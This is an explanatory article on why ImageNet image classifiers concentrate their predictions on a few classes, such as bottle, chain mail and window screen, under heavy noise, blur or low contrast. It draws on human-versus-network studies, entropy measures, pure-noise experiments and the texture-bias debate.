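# Why image classifiers predict a few classes when images are very noisy or blurred

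## What does it mean for predictions to collapse under noise or blur?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic operations. The constants in those operations, called weights, come from training on labelled images. Researchers often train and test classifiers on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 possible labels, or classes.

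Heavy noise or blur makes these networks less accurate, and a network often gives the same few answers for almost every picture instead of spreading its errors over all 1,000 classes. Predictions collapse when they concentrate on one or a few classes even though the test set has equally many images of every class. A favoured class is one that receives far more answers under a degradation than its share of the images. Several favoured classes are texture classes, such as window screen and chain mail, which a network can recognise mainly by a repeated surface pattern. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found a collapse in three networks but not in people, using 16 broad categories instead of the 1,000 classes.

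### From pixels to one answer

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers, for red, green and blue. A typical ImageNet network takes in 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Each layer transforms the output of earlier layers, and the last hidden layer produces a much shorter list of numbers called the feature vector. In ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network used in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (Orhan and Lake, 2019), the feature vector has 2,048 numbers.

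The final step is simple enough to write down. If $F$ is the feature vector of an image, the score of class $c$ is

$$z_c = w_c \cdot F + b_c$$

where $w_c$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $F$, and $b_c$ is a constant, the bias, which is the same for every image. This score is the logit of the class. (Statisticians use the word for the logarithm of the odds. As *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) points out, the logits of a neural network are related to log-odds but not equal to them.) A function with the name softmax then turns the 1,000 logits into 1,000 probabilities:

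$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two probabilities, $p_a / p_b$, equals $e^{z_a - z_b}$, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, while adding 5 to one of them makes that class about 148 times as probable relative to each of the others. Evidence for a class is therefore whatever in the input raises its logit relative to the others. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains that a class can lose probability either because the evidence for it has weakened or because the evidence for another class has strengthened. Only the logits distinguish the two cases.

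Training adjusts the weights and biases to give the correct label a high probability, by reducing the average of $-\log p_t$ over the training images, where $t$ is the correct class. *Fix your classifier* (2018) sets out this loss for the common design. If the training images contain no heavy noise, the loss does not directly constrain how the network behaves on it. The list of classes also has no entry for "cannot tell", so softmax must divide the full 100 percent among the 1,000 classes even when the input is pure static.

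### The 1,000 classes

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of a yearly competition picked 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The list has stayed fixed since 2012. The training set has 1,281,167 images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, so the most common class has less than twice as many images as the least common. The validation set, on which researchers usually test, has 50 images per class, 50,000 in all. Each class therefore makes up 0.1 percent of the validation set, and a classifier that predicted one class for 10 percent of the images would be predicting it 100 times as often as it appears.

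The classes include animals, plants, foods, tools and places, but not in proportions suited to describing the world, since 120 of them are dog breeds. Some classes are near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 15 to 21 percent of the validation images show objects from several classes, although each image has only one label.

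Because of these overlaps, predictions are somewhat uneven even on clean images. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, which matches images to written class names, on training images labeled "tiger cat", it predicted "tiger cat" for 6.9 percent and "tabby" for 57.2 percent. A class that receives a few times its share of predictions therefore does not by itself indicate collapse, and any measurement under noise should be compared with the same network's predictions on clean images.

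### What noise and blur do to the pixels

Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Additive Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel's value in each colour channel, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Results below 0 or above 1 are then set to the nearest limit, which is called clipping. The software package YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the code for ImageNet-C, the benchmark described below, in which $\sigma$ rises from 0.08 at the mildest setting to 0.38 at the harshest. At 0.38, about 19 percent of draws push a mid-grey value (0.5) to 0 or 1.

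Gaussian blur is not random. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, where a neighbour at distance $d$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. Here $\sigma$ is a distance in pixels, and it ranges from 1 to 6 in the same code. At $\sigma = 6$, about 86 percent of the weight lies within 12 pixels, so fine details such as fur, print and the weave of a cloth disappear, while large patches of colour remain. Noise, in contrast, adds fine detail that was never in the scene.

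ImageNet-C is the usual test bed for such damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 corruptions to them, each at five severities:

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
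| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

That makes 75 degraded copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The 15 corruptions include Gaussian noise but not Gaussian blur, which Hendrycks and Dietterich supply only as one of four extra corruptions for use while developing a model. The most similar of the 15 is defocus blur, which averages pixels over a disk instead of weighting them by a bell curve.

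The benchmark is designed to measure error rates, which can't reveal a collapse. A network that gets 90 percent of the noisy images wrong may have spread its mistakes over hundreds of classes or put them all in one. But each of the 75 copies contains the same 50 images per class as the original, so the true classes stay balanced at every severity, and anyone who saves the network's answers can count how many fall in each class. The benchmark is still in regular use. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on predicting when classifiers fail, tests on all 15 corruptions at all five severities. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5, the harshest level, because the damage often hides the object.

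Much of the best-known evidence on collapse comes from images that were corrupted differently. Geirhos and colleagues turned their pictures grey, cut the contrast to 30 percent, and then added uniform noise, in which every value between $-w$ and $w$ is equally likely, with $w$ up to 0.9. They did blur images with a Gaussian filter, but with $\sigma$ as high as 40 pixels. Severity levels therefore can't be matched directly between the two studies.

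### Two entropies that measure different things

Entropy, given here in bits, is a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided among options. It is zero when one option has everything. With $K$ options, its maximum is $\log_2 K$, reached when all have equal shares. That is 2 bits for four classes, 4 bits for 16, and about 9.97 bits for 1,000. Entropy can be calculated from a classifier's probabilities for one image or from its answers over a whole test set.

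Per-image entropy takes the softmax probabilities $p_{i,c}$ that the network gives for image $i$:

$$H_i = -\sum_c p_{i,c} \log_2 p_{i,c}$$

It measures the uncertainty that the network expresses about that picture, and researchers usually report its average over many pictures.

Response distribution entropy ignores the probabilities and looks only at final answers. Let $q_c$ be the fraction of all test images for which the network's answer is class $c$. Then

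$$H_{\text{resp}} = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

A perfect classifier reaches the maximum entropy on a balanced test set. A classifier that guesses uniformly at random also reaches it in the long run, because this entropy doesn't measure accuracy. The entropy falls as predictions concentrate on a few classes, and it is zero if every image gets the same prediction.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose there are four classes and degradation has removed every difference between the images, so the network assigns the same four probabilities to every image.

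| Probabilities for every image | Per-image entropy | Answers | Response distribution entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 bits | no class favoured | 2 bits, if chance breaks the ties |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | about 0.24 bits | always class 1 | 0 bits |
| (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | about 1.997 bits | always class 1 | 0 bits |

The top row needs its proviso because many programs settle a tie by choosing the first class in the list, which would make the predictions collapse even though no class is more probable than the others. Exact ties are rare in real networks, however. In the middle row, the network is confident and always gives the same answer, which is what most people would picture as a collapse. In the bottom row, the network is almost as uncertain as it can be, but its predictions have collapsed just as completely. A lead of 0.15 in the logit of class 1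 is enough because the prediction is the class with the highest probability, so a class that always leads, however slightly, is predicted every time.

The effect is more extreme with 1,000 classes. If one class gets a probability of 0.2 percent for every image and the other 999 share the rest equally, the classifier predicts that class every time, even though per-image entropy stays within a thousandth of a bit of its maximum. A good classifier on clean photographs shows the reverse combination. Its per-image entropy is low because it gives most of the probability to one class for each picture, and its response distribution entropy is high because the pictures differ.

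A network's uncertainty can change even when all its answers stay the same. Engineers often divide all the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, to make the network's confidence more realistic. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) proves that a temperature above 1 raises the entropy of the softmax output. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the answer doesn't either. A temperature of about 30 turns the middle row of the table into the bottom one.

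The two entropies that Geirhos and colleagues report should be interpreted with care because they cover different sets of classes. Per-image entropy covers the 1,000 ImageNet classes, while response distribution entropy covers 16 categories such as dog, bottle and truck. To get a network's answer, they added up the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each category, ignored classes that belonged to none, and chose the category with the largest sum. Window screen is not in any of the 16 categories, so even if a network gave it most of the probability, the recorded answer would still be a category such as "bottle" or "dog", chosen from the remaining probability.

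### Two readings of a collapse

On one reading, degradation only makes the network more uncertain. Noise or blur destroys the details that distinguish a teapot from a zebra, the gaps between the logits shrink, and the network predicts whichever class already had a small lead. On the other reading, degradation also consistently favors particular classes, because the network treats the grain of the noise or the smoothness of the blur as evidence for them. This raises their logits in nearly every image, whatever the image shows.

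The bottom row of the table is consistent with both explanations. Suppose that on clean images the logit of class 1 was already 0.15 above the others on average, and that noise only removed the much larger differences between images. Then only uncertainty has grown. If instead the average lead was zero on clean images and rose to 0.15 as the noise got stronger, the noise has supplied evidence for class 1. The predictions and both entropies are the same in either case, so distinguishing the two requires looking at the logits and how they change as the degradation increases.

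There is some support for each reading. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) studies networks like OpenCLIP using a method that returns a set of plausible classes instead of one answer. It reports that under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severity 5, the sets grew to between 146 and 271 classes on average, as expected if uncertainty rose. Yet for one family of networks, SigLIP, the sets contained the true class only 53 percent of the time. If the probabilities had only flattened, the sets should have grown further and kept the true class more often. Some probability had evidently moved to wrong classes, though not necessarily the same ones for every image.

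*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) shows a consistent direction more clearly, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes. Changes in brightness had little effect on how the labels were distributed across classes, but pixelation concentrated them heavily in a few. Under some corruptions, images from many different classes were predicted as the same class. The direction of the shift depended on the type of corruption, and the shift grew stronger with severity. Uncertainty alone would not obviously explain why the direction depends on the type of corruption, since a class that already had a lead should benefit under any type. However, CIFAR-10 has far fewer classes and much smaller images than ImageNet, so the results may not carry over, and label counts do not show which logits changed.

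## How do networks and people differ as images degrade?

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) compared three networks with people at the University of Tübingen. As the images got worse, the networks' answers became concentrated in a few categories, but the people's answers did not. The same group found the same difference in 2018 with other networks and more kinds of damage. This suggests that concentrated answers are not simply what any observer gives when there is little left to see.

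### One task for people and networks

Few people could pick one of 1,000 labels in a second or two, or name a hundred dog breeds, so the researchers offered 16 everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, elephant and bear), five vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane) and six household objects (bottle, knife, oven, chair, keyboard and clock). The photographs came from ImageNet's training images, which should, if anything, have helped the networks.

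In each trial, a person looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, saw the photograph for 200 milliseconds, and then saw a mask, a patch of strong random noise, for another 200 milliseconds. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with instructions to guess when unsure. The short exposure and the mask were meant to make the comparison fairer by leaving little time for later visual areas in the brain to send signals back to earlier ones. These networks have no such feedback because they process an image in a single forward pass.

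Every category appeared equally often at each level of damage, so perfect answers would give the maximum response distribution entropy, 4 bits. In the noise experiment, five people each saw 160 photographs per noise level, ten from each category. With so few answers, uniformly random guessing would average about 3.93 bits. In the 2018 study, the researchers calculated the entropy for each person and then averaged the results. Pooling the answers first could have hidden a collapse, for instance if one person always clicked "dog" and another always clicked "cat".

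Before adding the uniform noise, the researchers cut the contrast of the grey pictures to 30 percent, which squeezes all pixel values into the range from 0.35 to 0.65. A noise width ($w$) of 0.35 is therefore the largest that causes no clipping, while widths of 0.6 and 0.9 clip 17.2 and 44.4 percent of the pixels. Noise of width 0.35 has a standard deviation of only about 0.2, against 0.38 for the harshest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, but it is almost twice as strong as that noise relative to the picture, because the picture's contrast has been reduced.

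### Answers under uniform noise

The 2017 networks were AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and two successors, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Random guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time.

| | Correct, no noise | Correct, width 0.1 | Correct, width 0.35 | Most common answer, width 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% | about 46% | answers spread almost evenly |
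| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% | about chance | "bottle", 92.32% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% | about chance | "bottle", 85.71% |
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% | about chance | "dog", 62.50% |

Only one picture in 16 showed a bottle, so AlexNet predicted "bottle" almost 15 times as often as bottles appeared. Given the shares in the last column, the response distribution entropy could be at most 0.7 bits for AlexNet, 1.2 for GoogLeNet and 2.4 for VGG-16, which it would reach if the remaining answers were spread evenly over the other 15 categories. At widths of 0.6 and above, the entropy was close to 0 bits for AlexNet and GoogLeNet because they answered "bottle" for practically every image.

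People who see only static can still vary their guesses, and may do so on purpose after noticing that all the categories keep turning up. A network that always predicts its most probable category can't do this. (Drawing answers at random from the network's probabilities would spread them out, but the group found that accuracy then drops sharply.) Evenly spread human answers therefore reveal little about what people could see at the highest noise levels. They are more informative at a noise width of 0.35, where people were still right nearly half the time.

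### Matching accuracy instead of noise

The table compares people who could still recognise many of the pictures with networks that could recognise almost none. Perhaps the networks just found the task harder, and people would show the same favouritism if they did equally badly. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues also compared people and networks at noise widths where they were about equally accurate:

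| Accuracy | People | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 45.6% | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 16.8% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

AlexNet is a poor match in the top row because it reached only 70 percent accuracy without noise. In the lower two rows, the networks made about as many mistakes as people did, even though the networks had far cleaner images.

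For each row, the researchers counted how often each true category received each possible answer, and subtracted the network's percentages from the people's. They tested every difference for statistical significance, correcting for the 2,448 tests. If people and networks failed in the same way, few differences should be significant, and few were at 80.5 percent accuracy. At the two lower accuracy levels, the patterns differed substantially, and the networks' bias towards a few categories grew rapidly.

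So an accuracy of 45 or 17 percent does not by itself produce the collapse. But the matched comparison covers a milder collapse than the "bottle" figures do, because accuracy limits how far answers can concentrate in one category. With 16 equally common categories, a network that is right 45.6 percent of the time can give the same answer to at most about 61 percent of the images, because its correct answers in the other 15 categories make up the rest. AlexNet could reach 92.32 percent only because its accuracy had fallen to chance.

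However, matching accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two explanations for a collapse. A network's errors would differ from a person's whether the network had a small default bias toward "bottle" or the noise acted as evidence for "bottle".

### Other kinds of damage

The 2018 study compared people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 (a deeper version of ResNet-50) on twelve kinds of image manipulation, using 82,880 human trials. The blurred images were greyscale, at full contrast. People were much more accurate than the networks under uniform noise and blur, and slightly more accurate under low contrast and phase noise.

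A picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns, some fine and some coarse. Phase noise shifts each wave sideways by a random amount. Each wave keeps its strength, but edges and outlines break up because the waves no longer line up.

All three networks increasingly favoured certain categories as the images degraded. ResNet-152 predicted "bottle" for almost every image under strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, so it has no single built-in default. The favourites also differed between networks, as with "bottle" and "dog" in 2017, so the noise alone can't determine them.

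As images degraded, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 all settled on "bottle", so they were not simply falling back on the most common categories in training. The 16 categories together cover 207 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, of which 109 are dogs and only a handful are bottles. Geirhos and colleagues point out that relying on category frequency would have been a sensible response to an image with no usable content, and it would have favoured dogs. The 2018 study concludes more cautiously that class frequencies do not completely explain the biases.

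Lowering an image's contrast pulls every pixel towards mid-grey without adding any pattern, and at 1 percent contrast almost no picture is left. In the 2017 contrast experiment, all three networks also favoured a few categories more and more strongly as contrast fell, while people largely kept spreading their answers. The grain of the noise therefore cannot explain all of the networks' collapse onto a few categories.

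### Networks that become certain again

The final answers do not show how confident the networks were. For that, the 2018 study reports the average per-image entropy. (There is no human counterpart, because the participants only clicked on a category and did not rate their confidence.)

For every kind of damage, per-image entropy generally rose with the level of damage, as expected if the networks were losing information. But under uniform noise, it fell again at some of the higher levels in all three networks. The same happened with eidolons, pictures that a program scrambles by displacing their parts. ResNet-152 also became more certain again under strong blur, and was consistently more confident than the other two networks.

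When per-image entropy falls under strong noise, some logits must have risen relative to the others, so the noise must be supplying evidence for some classes. If noise only made the network less certain by shrinking the gaps between logits, entropy would rise and stay high.

Two things weaken the inference. First, an average over images does not show whether the same class gains each time. The concentrated answers suggest that it does, but they come from the 16 categories, while the entropy was calculated over 1,000 classes. Second, the two highest noise widths clip many pixels to pure black or white, which changes the kind of image a network receives as well as the amount of noise. Clipping can't explain the result for blur, where it affected fewer than one pixel in 100,000.

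### How the scoring shapes the favourites

The two studies used different methods to convert a network's 1,000 outputs into one of 16 categories. In 2017 the researchers discarded every class outside the 16 categories and took the category of the most probable class that remained. In 2018 they summed the probabilities within each category and took the category with the highest total. Both methods ignore 793 classes, so a network recorded as answering "bottle" may have given a higher probability to one of the ignored classes.

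This makes it hard to tell how severe the collapse would be over all 1,000 classes. A network could predict hundreds of different classes outside the 16 categories and still appear to collapse completely, if a bottle class always scored highest among the classes within those categories. It could also predict window screen for every image, yet its recorded answers would look varied if the highest-scoring of the 16 categories changed from image to image.

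Adding up the class probabilities in each category causes a further problem, which the group discovered after running the experiments. Suppose an image is so degraded that a network gives every class a probability of 0.1 percent. The "dog" category, which has 109 members, then gets 10.9 percent, while a category with a single member gets 0.1 percent. The recorded answer would be "dog" every time, even though the network favours no class.

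The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the network's probability for class $c$ given image $x$. The network learned these probabilities from data in which all 1,000 classes were about equally common, so $p(c) = 1/1000$. In the experiment the 16 categories are equally common instead. If category $C$ has $|C|$ classes, each of them should have a frequency of $q(c) = \frac{1}{16\,|C|}$, and the discarded classes should have a frequency of zero. What an image of a given class looks like has not changed, so the new probabilities are the old ones, reweighted by the ratio of the frequencies:

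$$q(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x)\,\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

Adding these up within a category gives

$$q(C \mid x) \propto \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} p(c \mid x)$$

which is the average probability of the category's classes. The completely uncertain network now produces a 16-way tie.

When the researchers rescored a ResNet-50, they found that summing had understated its response distribution entropy by up to 1.8 bits in some conditions and overstated it by up to 1.2 bits in others, out of a maximum of 4 bits. Accuracy on clean images changed only from 98.3 to 98.8 percent. They concluded that none of the paper's findings were affected. That seems fair for the overall trend, but with errors this large, the entropy at any one level of damage is only a rough figure.

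The evidence is also stronger for some of these favourites than for others. "Dog" and "bird" cover many ImageNet classes, so summing the class probabilities may have inflated ResNet-152's preference for them under phase noise. "Bottle" had no such advantage, and it was also the favourite in 2017, when the researchers did not sum probabilities. Even without summing, though, a category with many classes had more chances to be chosen.

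### The same pattern with Gaussian noise and blur

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, avoided the conversion by giving each network a new last layer with ten outputs, one for each of ten ImageNet dog breeds. They trained this layer on 250 clean photographs and left the rest of the network unchanged. The networks were VGG16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, a later version of GoogLeNet.

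Fifteen people recruited online classified the same test images. They had no time limit and could look at examples of each breed while deciding. The images had either Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.78, on a scale where white is 1, or Gaussian blur of 2 to 10 pixels. The noise levels went up to 0.78 because people still did well at about 0.4, which is slightly above the strongest noise in ImageNet-C.

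At high levels of damage, networks trained only on clean images mostly chose one or two breeds. Discarded classes and summed probabilities can't explain this, because the networks had only ten outputs, one per breed, and neither can the old last layer, because Dodge and Karam had replaced it. The feature vectors of very different dogs must have become similar in some way that led a newly trained layer to give them the same label. The test was small, though, with ten photographs per breed for each kind of damage.

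Dodge and Karam also found little correlation between the breeds that people mixed up and those that networks mixed up. People's accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster under noise.

A second experiment, reported in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), limited viewing time to 100 milliseconds per picture instead of leaving it unlimited. Eight people in a laboratory chose among eight easy categories, such as flamingo and elephant. They correctly classified 99.3 percent of the undamaged pictures. Under heavy Gaussian noise or blur, they were much more accurate than networks trained on clean images, which again tended to predict a single class whatever the picture showed.

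Dodge and Karam object that the Tübingen comparison is unfair to the networks, because people may have seen noisy and blurry pictures before and the networks had not. In Dodge and Karam's second experiment, networks trained on damaged images came much closer to human accuracy, and their errors looked more like people's. Geirhos and colleagues partly answer this objection with eidolons, scrambled images that hardly anyone sees in daily life. At one intermediate level of scrambling, people recognised 75.3 percent of them and the networks 38.3 percent, and the networks' answers again collapsed onto a few classes as the scrambling increased. Familiarity with a particular kind of damage is therefore unlikely to fully explain why people cope better.

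Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) later collected new human data and tested 52 models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, this time averaging the probabilities within each category. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most kinds of damage. The more accurate models also tended to make mistakes on the same images as people under blur, but not under uniform noise. These scores are not a test for collapse because they leave out every condition in which people averaged below 20 percent. That removes noise widths of 0.6 and 0.9 and blurs of 15 and 40 pixels, where a collapse would be easiest to see.

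### Noise as part of the object

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that something in noisy images themselves makes a network select a single category. They suggest that people see noise as a layer in front of the picture, like falling snow. A network may not separate the two and may instead treat the noise as part of the object's surface texture. Any object in a noisy photograph would then appear to have a grainy surface.

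Later work by the group made the idea more plausible. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) collects evidence that these networks rely heavily on texture. They can still classify pictures whose overall shape has been destroyed if the textures remain, but they do badly on sketches, which keep the shape without the texture.

But Dodge and Karam suggest that networks look for textures and that noise makes these hard to find. If so, noise should mainly make a network less certain. On the Tübingen account, the network treats the noise itself as evidence and could become confident of a wrong answer. The return of certainty under strong noise favours the Tübingen account, but that account can't cover every case, because the collapse also occurs under low contrast, where there is no grain to misread.

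Neither group tested its suggestion directly. The 16 categories were also poorly suited to such a test, because bottles are usually smooth and none of the other categories is a texture class.

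## Which ImageNet classes collect the predictions?

The 16-category experiments do not show whether networks favour texture classes such as window screen and chain mail. To test this, researchers have to let a network choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The clearest counts of which classes networks choose come from images that contain only noise.

### Answers to pure noise

*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) is about small changes to images that make networks misclassify them. In a side experiment, four ImageNet networks classified 1,000 images of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as ImageNet's pixels. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the harshest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The networks included BN-Inception, a successor to GoogLeNet, and DenseNet121, a 121-layer network with many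 extra connections between its layers.

| Network | Most common answer | Other answers | Response distribution entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | 99.3% chain mail | 0.3% prayer rug, 0.2% doormat, 0.2% chain | 0.07 bits |
| DenseNet121 | 93.6% prayer rug | 6.0% chain mail, 0.4% nematode | 0.36 bits |
| VGG16 | 98.9% doormat | 1.0% sandbar, 0.1% dishrag | 0.09 bits |
| ResNet50 | 78.8% window screen | 13.7% jean, 3.8% tennis ball, 2.8% armadillo, 0.8% golf ball, 0.1% goose | 1.05 bits |

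The four networks predicted only 13 of the 1,000 classes in their 4,000 answers. The entropies can be calculated from the percentages, and the maximum would be about 9.97 bits if the predictions were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes.

These percentages aren't directly comparable to a collapse on photographs, where the network stops separating images of different things, such as teapots and zebras. Two samples of static differ in almost every pixel, but they have nearly the same brightness, contrast and amount of fine detail, so it is not surprising that a network gives them the same label. The label each network assigns is more informative than the percentages.

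Menn and colleagues point out that chain mail, prayer rugs, doormats and window screens all contain simple shapes such as grids and squares. They suggest that a network starts from one of these simple classes and moves to another class only if the image provides more information. They call the starting class a "complementary class".

Menn and colleagues' own results on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 make the idea harder to assess. They gave 100 noise images to each of four networks. One predicted "cat" every time, another predicted "bird" every time, and the other two predicted a mixture of "cat" and "bird", mostly "cat". To explain this, they suggest that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures that a network learns to use those classes for anything it can't identify. So a class could become complementary because its shapes are very simple or because they are very varied, and it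 is hard to think of a result that would count against both explanations. A blank grey image would be a better test, because it contains even less information than noise and should therefore also get the complementary class, but they did not report one.

The less common predictions do not fit the hypothesis very well either. Jeans, tennis balls, armadillos and golf balls all have a fine, fairly uniform surface (denim, felt, small plates or dimples), but they do not share a grid of squares.

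### A network that favoured a bird

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, gave 100 random-noise images to Inception-v4, a later network from the same family as BN-Inception. The class with the highest average probability was "kite", the bird of prey, which isn't a texture like chain mail. Kite averaged 0.0836, followed by "envelope" at 0.0314, and the top five classes together had 0.196. Both averages are far above the 0.001 that each class would get from an even split, but the preference for kite is much weaker than BN-Inception's preference for chain mail.

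An average probability does not show how often "kite" was the final answer, because "kite" would win every time if it had 8 percent in every image and all other classes had less. If the reported standard error of 0.028 has its usual meaning, the probability of "kite" had a standard deviation of about 0.28 across the 100 images, about as large as it can be with that average. The network must then have been almost certain of "kite" for about eight images and given it almost no probability for the rest. Hechtlinger and colleagues do not specify the type of noise, so differences between the images may explain part of the difference from BN-Inception.

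They also give a general reason to expect odd favourites. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ given image $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of seeing such an image. Dividing by it discards the information that the image is unlike anything in the training data. Static is very improbable as a picture of any class, but it will be slightly less improbable for some class than for the others, and that class can still get most of the probability. Hechtlinger and colleagues therefore expect classifiers to favor a few classes almost arbitrarily wherever there is no training data. In their example, two standard classifiers trained on measurements of iris flowers agree fairly well near the data but differ greatly far from it.

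This argument needs no special starting class, and it explains how four networks trained on the same photographs can each predict a different class most often. It does not explain why so many of the most-predicted classes have a fine surface pattern. If the choice were completely arbitrary, dogs should come up often because ImageNet has many dog breeds, but none of the 13 classes in the pure-noise test is a dog.

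### Texture bias

One possible reason is texture bias, a tendency to classify objects by their surface pattern rather than their shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues measured this bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks classified the pictures into the same 16 categories as in the earlier noise experiments.

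Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The networks gave the texture more often than the shape: 57.1 percent of the time for AlexNet, 68.8 percent for GoogLeNet, 77.9 percent for ResNet-50 and 82.8 percent for VGG-16.

A network that relies on surface pattern might well assign static to a class with a fine, repetitive surface. But a stronger texture bias does not seem to mean a stronger collapse. In the 2017 experiment with uniform noise, AlexNet had the weakest texture bias of the three networks but the most concentrated predictions, while VGG-16 had the strongest bias and the least concentrated predictions. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, though, and the available classes did not include a texture.

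In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. They object that the repainted pictures also carried over colours and small shapes from the texture image, and that the texture filled the background as well as the object. People may also have favoured shape because they answered by clicking icons that showed outlines.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than setting two cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained, again with 16 categories. A ResNet50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed surfaces but preserved edges. It kept 28 percent when the image was cut into a 6-by-6 grid and the pieces were shuffled, while people kept 76 percent. They conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. A ResNet50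 trained with newer methods kept 62 percent of its accuracy after the shuffling, so the weakness depends heavily on training.

The dispute has limited bearing on the noise results, because Burgert and colleagues measured what a network needs to recognise an ordinary photograph. Static contains no object parts, so the network has to choose a class from the fine pattern alone. The distinction between shape and texture is also blurred for the favoured classes. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region with the same statistics everywhere, which can include small repeated shapes. The rings of chain mail are local shapes that together form a texture, and so are the cells of a window screen.

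### Answers to photographs of textures

If networks had one class for any picture with a pattern and no object, they should predict that class for real textures as well as for static. This can be checked against the results in *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024), for which Hoak and McDaniel ran a ResNet50 on 5,640 undamaged photographs and recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes it predicted. The photographs came from a texture collection with 47 categories, such as "striped", "cracked" and "woven", and the paper lists the three most common predictions for each category.

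Many of the predictions are sensible. The network labelled 73.1 percent of the honeycombed images "honeycomb" and 38.1 percent of the striped ones "zebra". Others reflect quirks of the training data. The most common prediction for polka-dotted images was "bib", and Hoak and McDaniel easily found several polka-dotted bibs in ImageNet.

But a few classes recur across textures that have little in common. Velvet is the most common prediction for paisley, wrinkled, stained, blotchy and marbled images, and is in the top three for stratified rock, lace and porous surfaces. Wool is the most common for flecked, matted and chequered images, and shower curtain for gauzy, lined, banded and pleated ones. The next table shows how many of the 47 categories have each class in their top three, for ResNet50 and the deeper ResNet152. It also includes Menn and colleagues' results on pure noise, which come from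 a separately trained ResNet50.

| Class | Texture categories, ResNet50 | Texture categories, ResNet152 | Share of pure-noise images, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velvet | 19 | 10 | 0% |
| Wool | 7 | 10 | 0% |
| Shower curtain | 7 | 11 | 0% |
| Honeycomb | 7 | 6 | 0% |
| Window screen | 3 | 4 | 78.8% |
| Doormat | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Chain mail | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Prayer rug | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Jean | 0 | 1 | 13.7% |

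ResNet50 classified at least 4.6 percent of all the texture photographs as velvet, about 46 times an even share, but none of the 4,000 predictions for pure noise were velvet. So these networks do not have a single class for every image that lacks an object. ResNet50 predicts window screen for a much narrower range of textures, mainly grids, meshes and crosshatching, which are regular patterns of thin lines. It apparently treats pure noise as more like a fine mesh than like cloth.

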